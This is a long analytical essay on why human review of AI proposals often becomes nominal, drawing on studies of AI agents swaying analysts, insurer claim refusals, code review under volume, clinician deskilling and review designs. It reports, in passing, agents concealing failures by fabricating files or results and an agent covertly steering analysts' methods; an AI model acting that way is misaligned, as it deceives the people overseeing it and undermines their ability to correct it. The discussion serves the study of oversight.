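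The objection is fair for a single analyst, but it is less reassuring to the board. Other analysts looking at the same data heard an equally honest argument for the opposite method and mostly accepted it. Each analyst could give the board good reasons for the method, but a coin toss determined which method the board got. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the alternative, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

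In a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss questions the widespread view that keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard. Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, connects Foss's essay with a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Users there checked that an answer had sources but didn't check whether the sources were up to date, and they were outdated. In Heil's view, the AI had already framed the answer and people verified it within that frame.

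Heil's users could have caught the out-of-date sources with a better check, because those were errors. A better check of the same kind doesn't help with a judgement call. When the agent frames the question as one about yield per hectare and the analyst confirms that the yields are right, she keeps the formal authority to decide, but the agent has most of the real authority.

### How far the result carries

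The trial's most important limit is that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for one option. An ordinary agent may describe both options evenly, and analysts would then probably follow it less than 86% of the time. It may also pick a method and write the code without discussing the choice, so the analyst may not realise there was one. The trial is good evidence that these analysts usually follow an agent that argues for one reasonable option, but weaker evidence of how often that happens in ordinary work.

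The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data and no real cooperative that a poor decision could harm. The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had advised farm cooperatives for ten years would probably have a view on what productivity means before opening the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with only 50 people, the trial could have missed all but a large difference, and none of those four factors measures knowledge of farming.

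Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops researchers from choosing whichever measure gives the best result, but they did so after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large for the choice of measure to explain much of it. It would matter more if the weaker results had fallen just below the 5% significance threshold, but they did not. Anthropic makes the agent and employs two of the three researchers, but it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how easily its product sways experts.

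### Fewer serious flaws, but not a fair comparison

IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. Analysts who used the agent were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

That comparison was not randomised, since only the agent's leans were assigned at random. According to 新智元, 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without the agent, so the percentages correspond to about 3 flawed analyses out of 50 with the agent and 6 out of 11 without it. A gap that large is hard to put down to chance, even with so few people, but the 11 may have differed from the others in skill, programming habits or how much effort they wanted to make.

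In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science used the same AI agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they completed less of the test.

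The two findings can both be true. An agent may prevent many of the coding mistakes that people make alone, while the people who rely on it most miss more of its mistakes. Iqbal's participants also chose how much to delegate, so weaker ones may have delegated more and would have done badly anyway.

If the agent does reduce serious flaws, that is a benefit, but it also makes the loss of judgement harder to see. A firm that counted flaws would see its analyses improve after adopting the agent. The count would not change if the agent also began choosing how the firm measures productivity.

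### Agreement among users of one model

In the trial, a coin flip determined which preferences each analyst's agent had. An ordinary agent's preferences vary less. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without a hidden lean, it chose the same set of options in 91% of 123 runs.

Suppose ten analysts at different firms face one of these choices and, without an AI agent, each would be equally likely to pick either option. The chance that eight or more choose the same option is about 11%. If they all use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 85%. Even if they follow an ordinary agent only 70% of the time, it is about 38%. Someone who reads the ten reports would reasonably take eight matching answers as a sign that the method is right, even though most of the agreement comes from the agents' shared preference. IT之家 reports that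 the researchers warn of this "false consensus" and say it could affect work such as reviews of AI safety.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found much more variety. They had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each investigate 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. Over 20 runs each, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex produced 359. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of the human teams.

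Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what they count. Alizadeh and colleagues count every statistical model an agent fits, while the trial's figure covers only the options the agent settled on. An agent that tries both measures of yield and then recommends one of them would look varied in the first count and uniform in the second. The tasks were also very different, and an agent may have a firm default on one question and none on another. Alizadeh and colleagues still give good reason to doubt that AI agents always narrow the range of methods. A firm would have to run its own agent repeatedly on its own kind of question to find out whether that agent does.

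Their study also shows that the conclusion can change even when the analysis doesn't. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs by default and in 90% when the prompt told it to look for supporting results, although its estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent had left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a verdict. A reviewer who recalculated every estimate would have found nothing wrong, but one who knew the rule beforehand could have seen that the verdict didn't follow from it.

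A second reviewer is a common safeguard for important decisions, and it works best when the two people might have disagreed. If both analysts ask the same agent how to measure productivity and it proposes yield per hectare, the second analyst may still catch a coding error the first missed. But their agreement adds much less evidence that yield per hectare was the right measure.

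## The conditions that make a review nominal

A reviewer stops a wrong proposal only if she has access to evidence of the error, looks at it, recognises the error, and objects. If any of these four steps always fails, she stops no wrong proposals. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, she stops only about 41% of them.

Five conditions commonly break this sequence: too little time, too many proposals, too little information, too little authority and too little competence. Some legal tests of human involvement depend on the same conditions. An outsider can check for each in records or on a short visit, without redoing the reviewer's decisions.

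### Time

Properly checking a proposal takes a minimum amount of time. A reviewer who has less can only accept or reject the proposal without properly checking it.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment. The system sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. A former company doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

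At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals in two months took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna's four-minute allowance for authorising a treatment in advance gives a rough idea of how long reading a case might take. At four minutes each, the refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, which is the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors over those two months.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid ordinary medical review of some claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated in an internal presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. On these figures, refusing the claims would save money only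 if doctors did not review them in the ordinary way.

One patient, the doctor Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 vitamin D test that Cigna refused to pay for as "not medically necessary", although it had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor cited the records and still defended a bad refusal, so more time for reviews would not have prevented every mistake. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal.

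Cigna disputed this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that the policies already reflected the medical evidence. A doctor might confirm a mismatch between two codes quickly, but she would only be repeating a comparison the program had already made.

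The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of a proposed class action in California go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna's own requirements call for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that he also found three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to sue on some counts.

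By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

To check whether reviewers have enough time, an outsider can divide their working hours by the number of cases and compare the result with how long a competent colleague takes to fully check a small sample. If reviewers have far less time per case than the colleague needed, that is strong evidence that the review is nominal, though ample time is little evidence that it is thorough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests two further signs of nominal review, which are review time that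 falls while the approval rate stays the same and review time that doesn't rise when cases get more complex.

### Volume

Even a well-staffed review runs short of time if the number of proposals grows faster than the number of reviewers. AI makes proposals easy to produce, but people don't read them any faster. If a team can properly check 20 proposals a day and 25 arrive, it has a backlog of 100 after four working weeks. Managers can then hire reviewers, limit the number of proposals or let people approve with less reading, and the last option costs least in the short term.

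*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer got accepted per month. The average active developer went from proposing 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. Because more people were also writing code, the company's total roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

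The table scales the company's figures to a starting total of 100 changes. The numbers are approximate because they come from multiplying the total by the reported percentages.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |

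People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI review tools filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Code quality did not visibly decline as human reviewers commented less. The share of changes that undid an earlier one, a common sign that bad code got through, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human comments had been preventing many serious faults, these measures would probably have risen.

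This is good evidence that volume can rise without ruining the product, at least over several months, but weaker evidence that people were still supervising. Reversals count only faults that someone noticed, and fewer people were reading the code. The proposals may have been good enough to need little correction, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. In either case, human review could have become nominal without the company's figures getting worse. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because their measures don't cover outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

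Reviewers at this company approved AI-written code no more readily than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The pressure of volume seems to have reduced review of all code.

Studies of open-source projects differ on how often AI-assisted changes are reviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to get human feedback. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that publish AI software, the share of changes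 reviewed by someone other than the author was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted work than for other work, which stayed at around 80%.

But that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. A project's average review rate can therefore look healthy even when its most prolific contributors' code is reviewed least often.

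A review may have become nominal when the number of objections stays flat while approvals climb. If proposals triple and their error rate doesn't change, a working review should produce about three times as many objections. A flat count means either the proposals have improved a great deal or reviewers are reading less.

### Information

Even with enough time, a reviewer can't catch an error if she can't see the evidence for it. A lawyer who gets only a summary of a lease may read every word of the summary and never learn that it omits an early termination clause.

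Rankings and defaults also hide options from the reviewer. If an AI system ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter sees only the top ten, the recruiter can reject a poor candidate on the list but can't rescue a good one ranked 140th. When a form arrives with "refuse" already filled in, the reviewer sees one answer and has to think of the others herself.

Reviewers can't catch errors that don't show in the information they are given, however skilled or careful they are. Suppose 50 proposals are wrong, and 30 of those errors can be detected only from the full file. A reviewer who sees just the summary can catch at most 20, or 40%. If she is very good at spotting those 20, she and her manager may think highly of the review even though it misses the other 30.

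Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received for refusal lacked basic details such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but when it described to the court what they looked at, it didn't mention the patient's medical file.

The problem is harder with AI agents because the agent often writes the account of its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, using a different source from the one requested or making up files. They also cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A person who reviews the plan or the closing summary is checking whether the agent's account is coherent, which it can be even if the work went wrong.

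*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use software agents, found that they did little monitoring while the agent was running, which makes them more dependent on what they can see afterwards. But they did much of their oversight before giving the agent a task, by configuring what it could do. Limits set in advance don't depend on the agent's report of what it did, so these developers had some control that a count of their reviews would not include.

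Giving reviewers an agent's full record doesn't solve the problem either. The record includes the agent's reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other programs, and it grows faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers design agents to display their processing in whatever form suits the system, but that the person overseeing an agent needs to "independently see into the loop". In practice, that person needs a manageable amount of evidence that was neither written nor selected by the AI.

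An outsider can test whether a reviewer is working from the proposal alone by choosing a fact in it and asking her where it came from. If she has to request access to another system or ask the AI, she probably is. Access logs show how often reviewers open the original documents. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who no longer ask questions have probably stopped reviewing.

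### Authority

A reviewer may have the formal right to reject any proposal but find it hard to use. Approval takes one click, while rejection may require a written reason, a conversation with a manager and an hour spent working out the right answer.

Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is wrong, *c* the effort it takes her to object and *b* the effort she would spend to stop an error. If she weighs only these, she objects when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. Suppose objecting takes 15 minutes and she would give up an hour to stop a wrong decision. She objects when she puts the chance of an error above 25%. If a form and a second signature raise the time to 45 minutes, she objects only above 75%. She notices the same problems as before but no longer acts on most of her doubts.

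Performance targets make it even harder for a reviewer to disagree. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. At the reported pace, a doctor who spent four minutes reading one patient's file could have signed 200 refusals in the same time. Although the scorecard did not track agreement with the program, a doctor who wanted to disagree would first have had to slow down. ProPublica did not report whether slow doctors lost pay or promotion, so it is hard to say how strong the pressure was.

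Pressure of this kind doesn't always stop reviewers from objecting. The software company in He and colleagues' study counted accepted changes, so a reviewer who held one up lowered a colleague's score. Even so, the share of proposed changes accepted fell from 91% to 85% over the period. Developers may have abandoned some of the unaccepted changes themselves, but the target clearly didn't make acceptance automatic.

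Many people who use AI agents have a conflict of interest even when they have no target to meet. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is trying to get a job done and is also supposed to oversee the agent doing it. A developer who rejects the agent's work delays her own. A claims doctor doesn't need a claim refused to finish her work, unless a quota creates the same conflict.

An outsider can often see this condition on the screen by counting the steps needed to approve and to reject, and checking whether only one of the two requires an explanation. Staff appraisals can also reveal it. If they reward the number of cases closed but not errors caught, objecting makes a reviewer's record look worse.

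### Competence

Reviewers also need to be able to recognise a mistake, and using an AI system may gradually take away the practice that taught them how. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents an argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When an organisation automates routine work and keeps a person to handle failures, that person gets less practice, and she knows less about the current case because she did not work on it herself. Yet the problems she has to handle are likely to be unusual and to need more skill than the routine work did.

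The lawyer with the leases learned to spot dangerous clauses by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If she now reads only recommendations, she may still recognize a dangerous clause after a year but may not after five. A junior colleague who joined after the AI system arrived may never have learned how. Bainbridge's argument has less force for a reviewer who still reads each lease and forms her own view, because doing so also gives her practice.

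#### The Polish colonoscopy study

Medicine offers some direct measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using such a tool routinely. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted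 for other factors.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational, without random assignment, so others are possible. The later group may have had fewer adenomas to find if doctors tended to use the AI on patients they thought were at higher risk, leaving lower-risk patients in the unassisted group. Seasonal or other changes at the clinics could also have contributed. All four centres were in one country. *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

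#### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

A newer trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Across 5,013 examinations, they measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

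| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end and three found them more often, as one would expect if there had been no systematic change.

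The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once the tool is gone. That is reassuring for doctors who give up the tool, but professionals who review AI proposals every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

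The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. They may not have relied on it much, in which case they had little reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but on average their final phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the final phase.

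The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the before-and-after comparison includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced, though general improvement over that time could again have hidden a loss.

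These results suggest that experienced doctors who do some of their work with AI and some without it may lose skill, but nobody has reliably established how large the loss is or how long it lasts. The skill studied is also a visual one that doctors use many times a day. The ability to judge a contract or a claim may fade more slowly, or it may fade without anyone noticing, since few professions measure it as closely as hospitals measure polyp detection.

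#### Designing agents for the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues go further than this evidence. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current ways of building and deploying agents contribute to the damage. In their view, developers judge agents on speed, accuracy and output and treat human oversight as a separate matter. They want developers to give the mental demands of overseeing an agent the same priority as its capabilities, and employers to protect reviewers' skills and attention.

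The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such proposals, and later reviewers will find them harder to question. The loop is plausible, but this is a position paper and doesn't measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often over many steps. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is permanent, and the Norwegian results give some hope that it isn't. The recommendation to design for reviewers holds either way, because someone who can't follow what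 an agent did will oversee it poorly even with all her skills intact.

To judge competence, an outsider can ask when each reviewer last did the whole task without AI and how well it went. Job titles and years of service are a poor substitute, since the 19 Polish doctors were all experienced. If none of the staff who joined after the AI system was introduced has ever done the work unaided, the organisation may be relying on skills that only its longer-serving employees have, and it will lose those skills when they leave.

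## Arranging the review so that it can change the decision

A reviewer with enough time, information, authority and skill can still approve a wrong proposal because of how the review is arranged. Whoever arranges it decides whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, what explanation comes with it, which cases she gets and how the AI words its recommendation. Researchers have tested several of these choices and found that some safeguards that sound obvious did little good.

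The best arrangement depends on what the organisation wants from the review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three aims, in order of difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and having the person and the AI decide better together than either would alone. A lawyer who only has to take over when the lease software breaks down needs a clear alarm and regular practice. To detect errors in individual recommendations, she needs the evidence behind each one.

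### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common safeguard is to have the reviewer write down a decision before seeing the AI's answer. A lawyer who first reads the AI's advice to sign a contract tends to look for reasons to sign, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she has already written that the contract should be renegotiated, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Answering first also keeps her in practice and leaves a record of what she would have decided alone.

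In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it.

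| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain.

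The experiment is weaker evidence for judging first than its reputation suggests, because the figures pool all three forcing designs and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. A 30-second wait may work as well as an independent answer. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chose the approval screen its staff preferred might well pick the one that lets the most errors through.

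Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of judging first in medicine. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, though the paper calls the participants physicians.

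All participants read that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers then lowered the share of correct recommendations from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

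Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Only six people, three in each group, reported noticing the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. The people who judged first caught about half the errors, roughly what they would have caught by guessing, even though their unaided answers had not become significantly worse over the four blocks. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, their first answer was correct whenever it differed from the AI's, but they often switched to the AI's answer.

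#### Why they gave way

Deferring to the AI makes sense for a doctor who believes it is right 96% of the time. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time (an invented figure) and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the two disagree on 27 of every 100 recordings, and the AI is right on 24 of those, so she should usually follow it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, they disagree on 50 of every 100, and she is right on about 37 of those. A single disagreement looks the same to her in both cases.

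The group that judged first also grew less confident in their initial answers from block to block, although those answers were about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. Salvador (2026) describes a similar result in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. In an experiment with 440 people, conflicting advice labelled as AI lowered people's confidence, most of all among those who rejected the advice.

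The experiment provides good evidence that judging first did not protect these participants, but much weaker evidence that it harmed them. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −2 to 27 points, so chance could explain the gap. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to say what caused the results in the final block. Real systems rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

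The same participants who overrode the AI too rarely when it was broken had overridden it too often in the first block, when it was working well. The AI was right on nine recordings out of ten in that block, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%. Participants averaged 81%, so they rejected roughly one or two of the nine correct recommendations.

### Where judging first may still help

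When the AI is accurate, people seem to lose little accuracy or time by judging a case before they see its answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. On difficult written cases, those who saw it first scored 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Chance could explain the difference between 85% and 82%. Answering first added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes.

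Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did score 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The AI scored close to 90% on its own, so they may have done better because they relied on it heavily. The trial therefore shows little about whether doctors would catch a bad AI. It does show that people can still use good advice after committing to an answer. When doctors who had answered first then consulted the AI, their scores on those same parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

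Everett and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the AI's diagnoses moved towards the doctor's when it was shown them. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for a comparable doctor's three diagnoses when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. An AI influenced in this way provides little independent confirmation, so the system should store the AI's answer before the reviewer enters hers.

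An organisation can also use the recorded answers to detect when the AI has become less accurate, which the heart-sound experiment did not try. In the example of the doctor who is right 75% of the time, disagreements rise from 27 in 100 to 50 when the AI's accuracy falls from 96% to 50%. She may not notice the rise over a busy week, but a program that counts disagreements across the hospital would show it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can track patterns over many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor who treats patients under time pressure. Counting works only if reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation, because seeing it moves their answers towards the AI's.

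A first answer gives limited protection on judgement calls. In the trial of 50, even analysts who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent argued against it. But the record then shows the switch, so a manager can ask the analyst what changed her mind, and she has to give a better answer than the agent's own argument.

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI also needs an alternative to backing down. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay the recording, but they had no other evidence and nobody to consult. When a lawyer disagrees with the AI, a firm could have her check the disputed clause or send the case to a colleague who sees neither her answer nor the AI's. This suggestion is an inference from how the experiment failed, and a firm would have to test it.

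### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many designers add an explanation to each proposal, hoping it will help reviewers spot bad proposals. Whether it does seems to depend on how much work the explanation saves the reviewer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats the reviewer as weighing effort against reward when she chooses whether to do the task herself, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. An explanation gives her no new reason to check if reading and verifying it takes about as long as doing the task. It helps when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify.

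To test this, they had people find the right exit from a maze with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route as a coloured line. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall. The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. In further experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

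The maze was a favourable test for explanations because the wrong ones always contained a visible error. In many professional decisions, the explanation is a fluent paragraph with no error that is as easy to see. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues studied such a case with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Some worked alone, some received only pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and others received both the recommendations and the model's written reasons.

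The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve decisions. It also reports that the reasons may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional projects.

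Accounts of the experiment differ on whether both kinds of AI help improved evaluators' performance. The later version found that both did, while *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), citing a 2026 version, reports that only the bare recommendations improved on people working alone. Both accounts report that written reasons made evaluators agree with the AI more often but did not improve their decisions, and *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests leaving the reasons out of screening.

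That advice goes too far for work where a reviewer can check the reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared visual puzzles with logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI was right 60% of the time on both. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanation got 72.5%. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the group without. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large.

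The explanations brought no such gain on the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation, either a text or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. People can check a written argument against the passage it refers to, but a description of a pattern in a picture may be as hard to verify as the puzzle itself, which would fit the maze results. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's errors on the logic questions.

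The format of an explanation probably matters less. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 doctors an AI's reasoning about lung disease as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so the experiment had little room to detect an improvement.

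A paragraph explaining why the early termination clause is acceptable mostly gives the lawyer with the leases a reason to agree. A link that opens the lease at that clause, placed next to the sentence in the recommendation that depends on it, makes it easier for her to disagree. An approval screen should therefore include the link and leave out most of the argument.

### Sending only some cases to a person

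A careful review of this kind takes longer, so few organisations can apply it to every proposal. Many use routing, which lets routine proposals take effect without review and sends a person only those where the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be serious.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the cost of a review. If the reviewer would catch every error, a case is worth reviewing when the expected loss, *p·L*, is greater than *r*. If reviewing a lease costs $400, a 1% chance of a $50,000 mistake justifies a review because the expected loss is $500, but a 20% chance of a $500 mistake does not, because the expected loss is only $100. If the reviewer would catch only half the errors, the expected loss has to be more than twice the cost of the review, or $800 in this example.

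Sending a reviewer the proposals the AI is least sure of can make much better use of her time. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, a reviewer who examined 200 caught 8 errors. If the 200 least certain proposals include 30 of the wrong ones, and she still spots 80% of the errors she sees, she catches 24. She also finds an error in about one case in eight, which gives her more reason to keep looking than a long run of correct proposals would.

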